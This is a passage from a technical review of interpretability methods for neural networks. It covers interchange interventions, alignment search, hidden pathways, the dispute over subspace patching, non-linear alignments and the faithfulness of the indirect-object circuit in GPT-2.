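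They compared its predictions with the network's output probabilities on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is a perfect match. The full algorithm averaged 0.95. An algorithm that used only position, without the blur, averaged 0.44, worse than the 0.50 from giving every entry the same probability. But position was almost all that mattered for the first and last entries, so the average would have been very misleading about them.

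All three mechanisms in this algorithm are active at once, and their influence varies with position in the list, whereas the combined algorithms for addition switch from one mechanism to another. A sharp boundary between "edge" and "middle" is therefore only a convenient summary. The boundary also moves with the length of the prompt. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues added 10,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of filler, positional information nearly vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first entry. A rule such as "the positional algorithm fits the first three places" may hold for short prompts but not long ones.

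The same problem affects circuit explanations, which pick out a subset of the network's components and connections. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, looked for a single circuit that handled both arithmetic and a memory task like the one above. They scored circuits on a scale where 1 means the circuit behaves like the full network and 0 means it does no better than the network with every component disabled. In Llama-3.1-8B, the shared circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on memory. But the circuit they found from arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on memory, and the one from memory alone scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The shared circuit merely combined parts of both, and its high scores did not reveal this.

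Rai and colleagues then varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter within single tasks. They compared 136 pairs of variants, counting a drop in score only if it exceeded the noise. In 43 pairs, the circuit for each variant also worked on the other. In 86, only one of the two circuits did, and in 7, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

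A single failed input doesn't show that the network handles that input by a different mechanism. Evidence for that has to come from many inputs that fail in the same way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) measured how far a circuit's behavior was from the full network's on individual inputs. On one input, the error was 0.267 for a circuit with 31 connections but about 80 for a larger one, although adding connections should bring a circuit closer to the full network.

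### English and Spanish

In the third case of the bucketing study, the researchers looked for a part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that holds the language people speak in a city, separately from its country, continent, location and time zone. Copying this part from a run on Paris into a run on San Francisco should make the network output French as the language of San Francisco. The alignment they found had an IIA of only 14.3% on new inputs, and about 10% of pairs were interchangeable. Yet the graph contained two dense groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%.

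The researchers conclude that the alignment keeps a coarse distinction between a few languages and loses the rest, but even that may be too strong a conclusion. A swap within the English or Spanish group replaces a language with itself, so the answer should never change, and dead neurons would pass every test. The 98% is therefore no evidence that this part of the network represents language, even for English and Spanish. Only swaps between languages could give such evidence, and they mostly failed.

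At the edge positions in the memory task, three out of four swaps within the group should change the answer if questions are spread evenly over four places in the list. Dead neurons, which never change the answer, would score about 25%.

### From familiar inputs to new ones

All of these regions come from inputs of the same kind as those used to find the alignment. A harder test is to keep the alignment fixed and change the kind of input. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) reports an early example with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to follow instructions. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model has to say "yes" if the amount is in the range and "no" otherwise.

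Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms. One has a variable for whether the amount is above the lower bound, and another has variables for both bounds. A third measures the distance from the middle of the range, and a fourth treats the range as a single unit. All four always give the right answer, but their best IIAs differed: 0.90 for the lower bound, 0.86 for both bounds, 0.70 for the midpoint and 0.72 for the single unit. A random rotation of the activations gave about 0.50 for the first two and 0.60 for the others, so the last two were not far above their baseline. They then tried the better algorithms on other inputs:

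| Inputs | Algorithm | Alpaca's accuracy | Best IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original task | Both bounds | 85% | 0.86 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets right | Both bounds | 100% | 0.88 |
| Only inputs that Alpaca gets wrong | Both bounds | 0% | 0.71 |
| $5.49 to $8.49 (used to find the alignment) | Lower bound | 94% | 0.94 |
| $2.51 to $5.51 (new) | Lower bound | 95% | 0.95 |
| Unrelated text before the instruction | Both bounds | 84% | 0.83 |
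| "True" and "False" in place of "yes" and "no" | Both bounds | 84% | 0.83 |

The alignment held up well, but the changes were mild. The new price range, for instance, was as wide as the old one. The 0.71 on wrong answers suggests that Alpaca often compares the amount with the bounds in its usual way even when its final answer is wrong.

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, asked whether an algorithm found on familiar inputs could help predict which unfamiliar inputs a network will get right. Their main method, counterfactual simulation, works as follows:

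1. Find the algorithm's key variable in the network, using familiar inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Run the network on a new input, and record its answer and the activations that hold the variable.
3. Copy those activations into runs on several of the familiar inputs.
4. Check how often these runs give the answer that the algorithm predicts after such a swap.

For example, suppose the network has to name the country Osaka is in and answers "Japan". The method can predict whether this is correct without using the right answer. It copies the value of the country variable from this run into runs on Lima and other familiar cities. If the network then answers "Japan" for those cities too, it probably got its original answer in the usual way, and the method predicts that the answer is correct. Otherwise, the method predicts a mistake.

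Huang and colleagues tried this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with five tasks and two unfamiliar versions of each. They chose changes that lowered the network's accuracy but left the task itself the same. Each test set had equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gets 0.5. They compared counterfactual simulation with the network's confidence (the probability it gives to its own answer) and with a classifier trained to recognize right answers from the activations at the end of the prompt. Some of the results on unfamiliar inputs were:

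| Change to the input | Confidence (best version) | Classifier | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese names in a task about who receives an object | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Another currency in the price task | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Only examples from Suriname in the country task | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| An extra, misleading option in exam questions | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |

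Counterfactual simulation did best on eight of the ten changes. On the country task, Huang and colleagues also varied how strongly a change affected the network. When the examples in the prompt came from Vietnam, the network's accuracy fell only from 90% to 89%, and the confidence measure scored 0.903. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell to 72%, and the confidence measure scored 0.693. Counterfactual simulation scored 0.932 with Vietnam and 0.931 with Suriname.

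Counterfactual simulation works less well when the algorithm leaves out most of the task. The exam questions come from many subjects, but their algorithm covers only the choice between lettered options. On familiar exam questions, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785 and confidence scored 0.810. Alignments with a higher IIA generally predicted correctness better, but this link disappeared as IIA approached 1. Some alignments in early layers had a high IIA but predicted poorly, probably because the network computes those variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right.

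An algorithm that only partly fits a network can be useful beyond the inputs it was derived from, because we can test whether it applies to each new input. But the test requires running the network on each input, so we can't use it to predict which kinds of input the algorithm won't fit.

### Choosing the region after the fact

An obvious objection is that researchers who draw a boundary around the swaps that succeeded will always find a region where the algorithm fits. A group with a single input fits perfectly by definition. Pîslar and colleagues are open to this objection because their procedure selects groups and scores them on the same swaps.

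Luck alone can't produce large groups, though. Suppose each pair of 1,000 inputs has a 70% chance of being interchangeable, independently of all other pairs. The largest perfect group would then have only about 26 members. So if a group has hundreds of inputs, the failures follow some pattern.

Even so, a score from a region chosen in this way is weak evidence about new inputs. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, argues that researchers should state before they start which distribution of inputs and swaps a score will describe. They may still test more swaps of the kind that has failed so far, but they then have to reweight the results, because a plain average would describe the swaps they picked instead of the stated distribution. If they choose a region first and then test it on a fixed number of new random swaps, a standard bound shows that about 4,600 swaps are enough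 to estimate the IIA to within 2 percentage points with 95% confidence.

The bucketing study does test its regions on new inputs. For the memory task, the researchers trained one classifier on the position of the item in question. It assigned inputs to the well-fitted group when the item was in one of the first three positions or the last, and the IIA for new inputs in this group was 90%. The IIA was 98% for the group chosen by another classifier, which used features from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents activations as a long list of features, most of them zero for any one input. So the region wasn't an artifact of the original sample, and the network's activations predicted its boundary better than position alone. But the new inputs came from the same template, so the result doesn't show that the boundary would hold for other prompts.

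Wu and colleagues show why new kinds of input matter. They applied their search to a network with random weights, which can't do the price task. In some places the search still found alignments with an IIA of up to 69%, close to the 66% one would get by always predicting the most common answer. They also found alignments that made the network output "dog" and "give" instead of "yes" and "no". The random network's IIA fell to 0% on the new price range, the added text and the changed answer words, while Alpaca's stayed above 80%.

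Held-out prediction doesn't solve every problem, however. In the language task, a classifier predicted with 90% accuracy which group a new city belonged to, but this only requires telling English-speaking cities from Spanish-speaking ones. Its success shows that the groups are real and that the network's activations contain information about language, but not that the alignment found that information, because aligning to dead neurons would also have passed every swap within each group.

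## How the test itself can produce a match or a mismatch

Aligning a variable to dead neurons is the simplest way to get correct swaps that show nothing about how a network works. Two other problems are harder to notice. A swap can put the network into a state that no input produces, where it may behave differently, and researchers can allow alignments so flexible that almost any algorithm fits. Both can make a score too high. Unnatural states can also make it too low, as can overly rigid alignments.

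### States that no input produces

Each interchange intervention combines parts of two runs, and the combination may never occur in a single run. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show this with a geometric argument in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius r centered at (0, 0). The rightmost activation is (r, 0) and the top one is (0, r). If we copy the first coordinate of the rightmost activation into the top one, we get (r, r). This point is r√2 from the center, about 41% farther out than the farthest natural activation. With enough pairs, swapping produces points outside the original shape unless that shape is a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates. Such a box already contains every combination of its coordinate values, so swaps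 never create a new one.

Grant and colleagues also tested three common methods, including a version of distributed alignment search on a 7-billion-parameter language model. All three produced activations that differed measurably from the natural ones.

Some of these differences are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activations h by a weight matrix W, then any change v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh. Such changes make up the null space of W. Other differences activate what Grant and colleagues call a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after an intervention. In their example, four activations a, b, c and d feed three units:

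$$u_1 = \max(0,\; 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5d - 0.5)$$
$$u_2 = \max(0,\; b - 0.5) \qquad u_3 = \max(0,\; a + b - c - d)$$

The network outputs class A if the three units add up to more than 0, and class B otherwise. To turn B into A, we add the average class-A activation minus the average class-B activation, which is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

| Activations (a, b, c, d) | u₁ | u₂ | u₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
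| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Second B after the change: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |

The intervention works both times, but the first time it works only because of u₃, which is 0 for every natural input. That first success is therefore not evidence of how the network normally recognizes class A.

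The same network can also produce a misleading failure. Setting the layer to the average of the two natural class-A activations, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), makes all three units 0, so the network outputs B. Someone who saw this result might wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't distinguish the classes. Backup components that take over after an intervention can also hide a real effect.

Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues add another layer to the example, with a context signal and a third class, C. The first altered activation still gives A when the signal is weak, but it gives C when the signal is 1. No natural activation gives C at that strength. A researcher who tested only weak signals would miss this side effect.

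An unnatural state matters a great deal if the claim is that the network normally uses certain activations to reach its answer, but it needn't matter if the claim is only that changing those activations controls the output.

### Planting a wrong mechanism on purpose

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful swaps went through the normal mechanism. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, addressed this by adding hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before, but an intervention could activate them. Liu and Chen compared the result of each intervention with the pathways on and off. If turning the pathways off made a correct answer incorrect, the success had come from the wrong mechanism. The models had to continue a sentence such as "The king from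 Paris said that" with "he" or "she" in one task, and choose between "is" and "are" in the other.

Measuring how far the altered activation is from natural ones did not reliably catch these cases in Liu and Chen's tests. They scored detectors on how well they ranked wrong-mechanism successes above genuine ones, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two distance measures scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the "he" or "she" task, and no higher than 0.62 on the other task. A score below 0.5 means that the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural activations than the genuine ones were. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can alter the answer through a planted pathway, while the normal mechanism often needs a larger one.

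Their own detector repeats the intervention while keeping each neuron later in the network within the range it has in normal runs with the same answer, and measures how much of the answer's lead disappears. It scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathways pushed individual neurons out of their normal range. But when every neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored 0.39 to 0.70 on the three larger models. A version that also checks combinations usually did better, but it scored only 0.48 for Qwen2.5-7B on the "he" or "she" task.

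Distributed alignment search makes the problem worse because it favors any direction that gives the right answers. On the "he" or "she" task, Liu and Chen ran the search on models with the more visible kinds of planted pathway. In 81% to 100% of the search's successes, these pathways supplied more than half of the answer's lead. On the "is" or "are" task, that share of successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 but 47% to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B.

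These figures don't measure how often hidden pathways occur naturally. In the unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions relied heavily on neurons outside their normal range. This is reassuring only about pathways that push neurons out of range. When Liu and Chen ran the same check on the planted pathways, it caught 80% to 94% of the interventions that succeeded through the wrong mechanism with neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those in which every neuron stayed in range.

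### The dispute over subspace patching

The idea of a hidden pathway comes from *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), which examines swapping a subspace of a layer instead of whole neurons. The paper argues that a direction can seem to carry a variable when it merely combines two unrelated parts. One part differs between the two inputs but has no effect on the output. The other could affect the output but is the same for both inputs. Swapping along the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second.

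Their simplest example is a network that copies a number x. It has three hidden neurons, h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. Normally the output depends only on h₃, because h₁ isn't connected to it and h₂ is always 0. If the base input is 1 and the source input is 5, a swap along the direction (1, 1, 0) changes h₁ + h₂ from 1 to 5 without changing h₁ − h₂ or h₃, so it adds 2 to both h₁ and h₂. The activations go from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is what a swap of x should give, even though h₃ didn't change.

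Makelov and colleagues report the same effect in GPT-2 small, which they tested on unfinished sentences. Each sentence introduces two people, such as Mary and John, and breaks off as John gives something to someone, so the next word should be "Mary". They found a direction in one layer that seemed to carry the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributes very little to the task. They also found another direction for the same information elsewhere in the network, and it held up in further tests of how the network uses it, so they don't reject subspace swaps in general.

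*A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) first objects to the test for an illusion. The test removes the part of a direction that the next layer ignores and repeats the swap along what remains. If the effect is much smaller, the direction counts as illusory. Wu and colleagues apply this test to h₃, the direction (0, 0, 1), which both sides accept as the right one. What remains is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and the swap gives 1.8 instead of 5, so h₃ counts as illusory. The same calculation for the suspect direction gives 2.6, so the right direction does worse on the test than the wrong one.

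Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues rescale the remaining part to length 1, and say that this would make the test's error even larger. In this example, rescaling reduces the error instead, because both directions give 5 again and the test accepts both. But the example is a poor trial of the rescaled version, because a network with a single output leaves only one possible direction after rescaling.

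Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the effect is real and deserves a better name than "illusion". Since 2h₂ = (h₁ + h₂) − (h₁ − h₂), we can describe the network as computing x − x + x, where two copies of x normally cancel out. The swap changes one of those copies, and they think a good method should find this fact about the network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this description but doubt that it fits real networks. Their results suggest that such a direction exists in nearly every layer of a certain type between two components that communicate, and they find it implausible that networks contain canceling copies in all those layers.

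The third objection is that the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. In the layers in question, the directions had an IIA of 0% to 4.2%, while GPT-2 gets 91.6% of the sentences right. Wu and colleagues regard 4% as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had instead measured how much a swap reduced the correct name's lead over the other. Because IIA counts only the top answer, a swap can shift the scores considerably and still produce an IIA near zero. The directions therefore don't reliably control the answer, though they may still affect the scores.

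The two sides agree on the algebra, and much of their disagreement is about which claim a successful swap supports. In the copying network, the direction (1, 1, 0) gives full control over the output. But if we delete h₁ and h₂, the network still copies every number correctly, so the normal computation doesn't need them.

Liu and Chen's experiments partly support both sides. In models with planted pathways, the search still found successes when they barred it from the directions that carried the real signal. On the "he" or "she" task, most of these successes went through the pathways, as Makelov and colleagues would expect. In the unmodified Pythia-6.9B, a search barred from the signal's own direction and the layer's main direction of variation still succeeded on 24% to 33% of examples, depending on the task. None of these successes relied heavily on out-of-range neurons, which fits the view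 of Wu and colleagues that real signals spread over many directions. But in Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 such successes on the "is" or "are" task relied on out-of-range activity, and nobody knows whether a hidden pathway caused them.

### A perfect alignment for almost any algorithm

Swaps along a direction use a linear alignment, such as a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, consider alignments that can be any invertible function of a layer's activations. They prove that a perfect alignment then exists between any algorithm and any network that meet five assumptions:

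- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, there are activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has room for each of the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a spare neuron in every layer.
- The network solves the task, and so does the algorithm.

We can illustrate the proof with the earlier AND network that had an IIA of 81.25%. We number its four inputs 1 to 4 and choose an alignment that maps the activations for input 1 to the pair (1, 1), those for input 2 to (2, 2), and so on. We then assign the first coordinate to p and the second to q. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so we can read p from the first and q from the second.

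Swapping p from input 3 into a run on input 2 gives the pair (3, 2), which no ordinary run produces. The alignment has to turn this pair back into activations, and we can choose any unused ones, so we choose some that make the network output what the algorithm gives after this swap. Once we do the same for all 12 mixed pairs, every swap gives the right answer and IIA is 100%.

The general proof repeats this construction layer by layer. The first two assumptions allow every state to have a code in which each coordinate identifies the whole state. The third guarantees suitable activations for every mixed code, and the spare neurons carry information to later layers. But the intermediate steps of the algorithm need not exist anywhere in the network, because whoever builds the alignment works out the algorithm's answers in advance and stores them in the alignment. *Programmable Semantic Interventions*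 (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) points out that IIA uses only the algorithm's final output after a swap. The score therefore does not penalize storing the answers in this way.

Sutter and colleagues also tested whether one can learn such alignments in practice, using invertible neural networks as non-linear alignments. On the hierarchical equality task, linear alignments did much worse in the third layer than in the first, but non-linear ones did almost perfectly in every layer. The apparent location of the variables therefore depended on the kind of alignment. Even on an untrained network with random weights, the most complex alignments had an IIA above 80%.

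They then tried Pythia language models of four sizes on sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". The algorithm had one variable, for whether the names come in the order A, B, A or A, B, B. Only the two larger models learned the task, but with random weights, models of all four sizes reached an IIA of 100%. The two smallest models scored lower after full training than before it, though they couldn't do the task at either point.

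These networks don't solve the task, so they break the fifth assumption. A high score is still possible because a swap replaces the network's activations with ones the alignment constructs, which can produce answers the network wouldn't give by itself.

Even if a perfect alignment provably exists, a search may not be able to learn it from a limited set of examples. IIA was low when the test sentences used names that hadn't appeared in training. On the equality task, Sutter and colleagues also tried an algorithm that just copies the first object and then computes the answer in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every kind of alignment, and they suspect that their alignment networks were too small for it.

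### Several explanations for one network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) show in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* that the usual tests can fail to single out one explanation even for very small networks. They trained networks on Boolean functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. Several circuits reproduced the same behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms also aligned with the same network, and a single algorithm could align with different subspaces.

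Two algorithms can fit the same network without conflicting. If the three-step equality algorithm fits a network perfectly, so does a shorter one that has a variable only for the first pair and does everything else in one step. The shorter one just gives less detail. The problem is more serious when two explanations give different accounts of the same step, because at most one can describe what the network normally does. Running more swaps of the same kind won't show which, if either, does if both predict the same outputs.

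### Control and prediction

The theorem revives an old objection in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a computation only requires some mapping between physical and computational states, then it is trivially easy to implement one. A common reply was that the mapping must also preserve causal relations. The alignments of Sutter and colleagues preserve these relations, at least for the swaps the theorem covers, but implementation is still trivially easy.

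In their paper on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion for a minimal notion of implementation. With a perfect alignment, however strange, we can in principle work out which intervention on the network has the same effect as any given change in the algorithm. They regard the theorem's proof as a recipe for this kind of control. But they deny that every true claim of implementation explains much. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, and for that they need an alignment that uses states "native" to how the system works.

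Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation. If the child compares the pictures in each pair and then compares the results, we expect success with up and down arrows too, as long as the child can tell the arrows apart. That prediction relies on the new pictures producing the same internal "same" or "different" state as the old ones. The stored codes in the AND example give us no such reason to expect success on new inputs, because we can't say anything about an input until the codes include it. The codes also give us control without an explanation, because someone has to run the algorithm to build the alignment.

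This reply leaves open how to recognize a native alignment. A natural test is to keep the alignment fixed and try it on new kinds of input. The non-linear alignments that failed on new names did badly on this test, while the linear alignments for Alpaca in the price task did well because they still worked with a new price range and new answer words.

### The case for linear alignments

Most researchers avoid the problem by allowing only linear alignments. Muratore and Mathis, for example, do so because non-linear ones "weaken what a successful abstraction certifies". This is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that networks store variables linearly.

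A better argument is that a layer usually starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so later parts of the network can easily read a variable that lies along a straight direction. Linear alignments have also worked for many tasks, including arithmetic, factual recall and grammar. Geiger and colleagues say they know of no variable in a pretrained large language model that is stored non-linearly and plays a causal role. In the Pythia experiments, as the largest model learned the task, the IIA of the linear alignment rose roughly in step with the model's accuracy, while the most complex non-linear alignment scored near 100% from the start. Sutter and colleagues find it tempting to take this as support for linear storage, but say they can't formalize the intuition.

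A linear test can produce a mismatch even if the network uses the algorithm. For example, some small recurrent networks store a sequence by giving each symbol a direction and each position a different magnitude, which a linear alignment can't separate. Language models represent the days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix. A circle fits inside a two-dimensional linear subspace, so a linear alignment can move the whole variable, but it may not separate the parts that an algorithm treats as distinct.

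Linear alignments are not always strict enough either, since the misleading direction in the copying network was linear. Choosing a single direction in a layer with 4,096 neurons means setting 4,095 independent numbers, which can easily fit chance patterns in a small set of examples. Sutter and colleagues found that linear alignments sometimes had a higher IIA than the network's own accuracy, which suggests that part of the solution came from the alignment.

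So linearity is best treated as a hypothesis about how a particular network stores a particular variable. Under an even stricter rule, which allows only groups of whole neurons, the rotated AND network would have failed the test even though it implemented its algorithm. Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations, and how complex they may be. They proposed controls for memorization and measures that penalize complexity, but never agreed on a single rule.

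### When a lower score is better evidence

How strongly a score supports an algorithm depends on how likely that score would be if the network didn't use the algorithm:

$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{the network uses the algorithm})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{the network does not use it})}$$

If an alignment can reach 100% on a network with random weights, a perfect score is almost certain whether or not the network implements the high-level model, so it is almost no evidence that the network does. Alpaca's 0.90 in the price task is imperfect, but it is better evidence than the 100% from an unrestricted alignment, because it was well above a random rotation's score. A random rotation is a weak baseline because nobody optimized it. The search on the network with random weights is a fairer comparison because it had the same freedom, and Alpaca's score was clearly higher than the score from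 that search too.

In Liu and Chen's experiment, a lower score had better evidence behind it. They ran distributed alignment search on GPT-2 with planted pathways of the visible kinds, using the "he" or "she" task. Without any restriction, 94% to 98% of swaps succeeded, but planted pathways dominated nearly all of these successes. When a penalty discouraged unnatural activity in later layers, the success rate fell to between 87% and 89%, and planted pathways dominated fewer than 5% of the successes. As a share of all swaps, successes that didn't rely mainly on a planted pathway rose from under 2% to at least 83%. The penalty isn't a complete solution, because planted pathways still dominated at least 92% of the remaining successes when the search couldn't use the directions that carried the real signal.

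Two nearly equal scores can also differ in how good they are as evidence. On an artificial task, Grant and colleagues compared an alignment with an IIA of 0.997 to one with an IIA of 0.999. The activations produced by the first were more than four times as far from the natural ones as those produced by the second, using a measure of distance between sets of activations. In a related experiment, alignments with larger deviations tended to do worse on classes they hadn't been trained on.

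Restricting the alignment makes success more informative but failure harder to interpret. If a linear alignment matches on 80% of swaps, the other 20% might fail because the network does something else on those swaps, because it stores the variable non-linearly, or because the swaps created unnatural states. We can partly separate these possibilities. If a slightly more flexible alignment fixes the failures in the trained network, works on new kinds of input, and gains little on an untrained network, the linear restriction probably caused them. If the failures disappear when the altered activations are kept close to natural ones, the unnatural states probably caused them. Failures that remain after both changes are better evidence that the algorithm leaves out something the network does.

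## What the unexplained remainder contains

Suppose an explanation of a network passes fair tests but accounts for only 87% of the behavior. The other 13% is the residual, a term that also covers internal activity the explanation doesn't account for. The residual might contain a second mechanism that nobody has found, approximation error, or the sum of thousands of small effects that no short algorithm describes. The percentage alone isn't enough to tell which of these it contains.

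### The indirect-object circuit

The figure of 87% comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a well-known early study of a circuit in a language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues looked for the parts of GPT-2 small that complete the sentences about Mary and John, which Makelov and colleagues later used. John's name appears twice, the second time as the giver, and the right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. A simple algorithm for this is to find all the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one left.

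The circuit consists of 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, which are components that move information from one position in the text to another. Three groups of heads do most of the work:

- Duplicate token heads detect at the second "John" that this name has occurred before.
- S-inhibition heads carry this information to the end of the sentence and steer the next group away from "John" (the S stands for "subject").
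- Name mover heads copy the remaining name to the output.

Two smaller groups help to detect the repetition, and another group, the negative name mover heads, pushes against the right answer.

The network's score for "Mary" is on average 3.56 higher than its score for "John". To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on similar sentences about three unrelated people. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the grammar. The average lead fell to 3.10, or 87% of the original. They didn't change the network's other main components, the MLP layers, which process each position separately. The network can't do the task if all the MLP layers after the first are disabled, so the 87% relies on a large part of the network that the circuit doesn't explain.

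Wang and colleagues then disabled all the name mover heads at once. The lead fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They picked out the eight with the largest effect and named them backup name mover heads. Four of these already behaved much like name movers, while the others did various things, such as copying both names equally. The backups may exist because GPT-2's training switched off random parts of the network, which would favor networks with spare components, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

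The full circuit, which includes the backup heads and negative heads, missed the network's average lead by 0.46, while a simpler circuit without either came within 0.1. A less complete circuit can leave a smaller residual because an average shows only the net effect, so omitted heads that favor the right name can cancel omitted heads that oppose it.

A better check for missing parts is to remove the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the network M, and compare the average leads F that remain:

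$$\text{incompleteness}(K) = |F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

If the network has a backup for the removed heads that the circuit lacks, the network keeps working and the circuit doesn't. The gap in performance between the two was small when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for sets that produced a large gap, adding one head at a time, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's normal lead. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The result is good evidence that the circuit is missing something but gives little idea of what.

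### Causes that cover for each other

Backup heads are an example of a general problem that Mueller (2024) describes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*. Suppose Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same time, and either rock alone would have broken it. The bottle still breaks if we remove just one rock, so if we test the causes one at a time, we will conclude that neither rock mattered.

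Suppose a unit in a network has the value min(1, a₁ + a₂) and both inputs are 1. Removing either input alone leaves the value at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Backup heads are a case of preemption, in which the second cause has little or no effect as long as the first one works. Removing the name movers has a small effect because the backups then do the same job, and removing the backups has a small effect because the name movers still work.

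Redundancy can also lower interchange intervention accuracy. If a network stores two copies of a variable and the alignment covers only one, a swap leaves the other copy at its old value, and the output may stay the same when the algorithm predicts a change. The algorithm can fail on such swaps even when it has the right variable. The fix is to extend the alignment to the second copy.

As a remedy, Mueller recommends adding causes one at a time as well as removing them one at a time. If both inputs start at 0 and we set one of them to 1, the unit's value goes from 0 to 1, so we can detect each cause separately. Removing causes singly is still necessary because adding them singly would miss the opposite case, where the unit needs both inputs. This takes less computation than removing components in combination, since 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples, and larger sets soon become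 impossible to check.

It is unclear how often simultaneous overdetermination occurs. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated it in a large language model, and that when an effect has several causes, they usually add up, so removing any one of them makes a measurable difference. Mueller still considers missing a few causes a problem, because networks may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and researchers would then keep missing the same kinds.

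Researchers can also miss a cause because they measure only its effect on the final output. An earlier study of Pythia 70M, a very small language model, found a feature for continuing sequences such as "1, 2, 3", but the circuit it identified included nothing that activated this feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the outcome and found features earlier in the model that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, and then increasing sequences, so part of the first circuit's residual came from the choice of outcome.

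### One circuit, many residuals

The size of a residual also depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the network. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) retested the indirect-object circuit with small changes to the method. Faithfulness scores were much higher when they cut connections instead of whole heads. When they also respected the word positions the circuit specifies, the median was well over 100%, meaning that the circuit typically favored the right name more strongly than the full network did. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with those from a single other sentence instead of an average, and also when they replaced activations at every position.

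The order of the arithmetic also changes the result. Suppose the network's lead is 4 on one sentence and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's lead is 3 and 1. If we average the leads first, the circuit recovers 2 out of 2.25, or 89%. If we compute a percentage for each sentence first, we get 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On real sentences, Miller and colleagues found outliers of tens of thousands of percent. These probably mean little, since the percentage becomes very large whenever the network's own lead is close to zero. But the middle half of the sentences also spanned up to 50 percentage points, so the circuit doesn't consistently recover 87% of the network's lead on each sentence.

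Each method answers a different question, so no single one is right. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny network built from a known program that computes the proportion of x's among the characters so far. One of the network's connections carries only the characters' positions, which are the same for every input. Replacing the connection's values with those from another input therefore changes nothing and makes the connection seem unnecessary, while setting them to zero destroys the position information and makes it seem essential.

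Similarly, averaging over similar sentences preserves the information that a name should come next. The indirect-object circuit therefore explains why GPT-2 ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it predicts a name. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 ranked the right name above the other in 99.3% of sentences. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same network on this task. The gap is probably due in part to cases where the network ranks "Mary" above "John" but ranks a word like "the" above both. A circuit for choosing between two names can't explain such mistakes, even if it scores highly.

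### Kisses and necklaces

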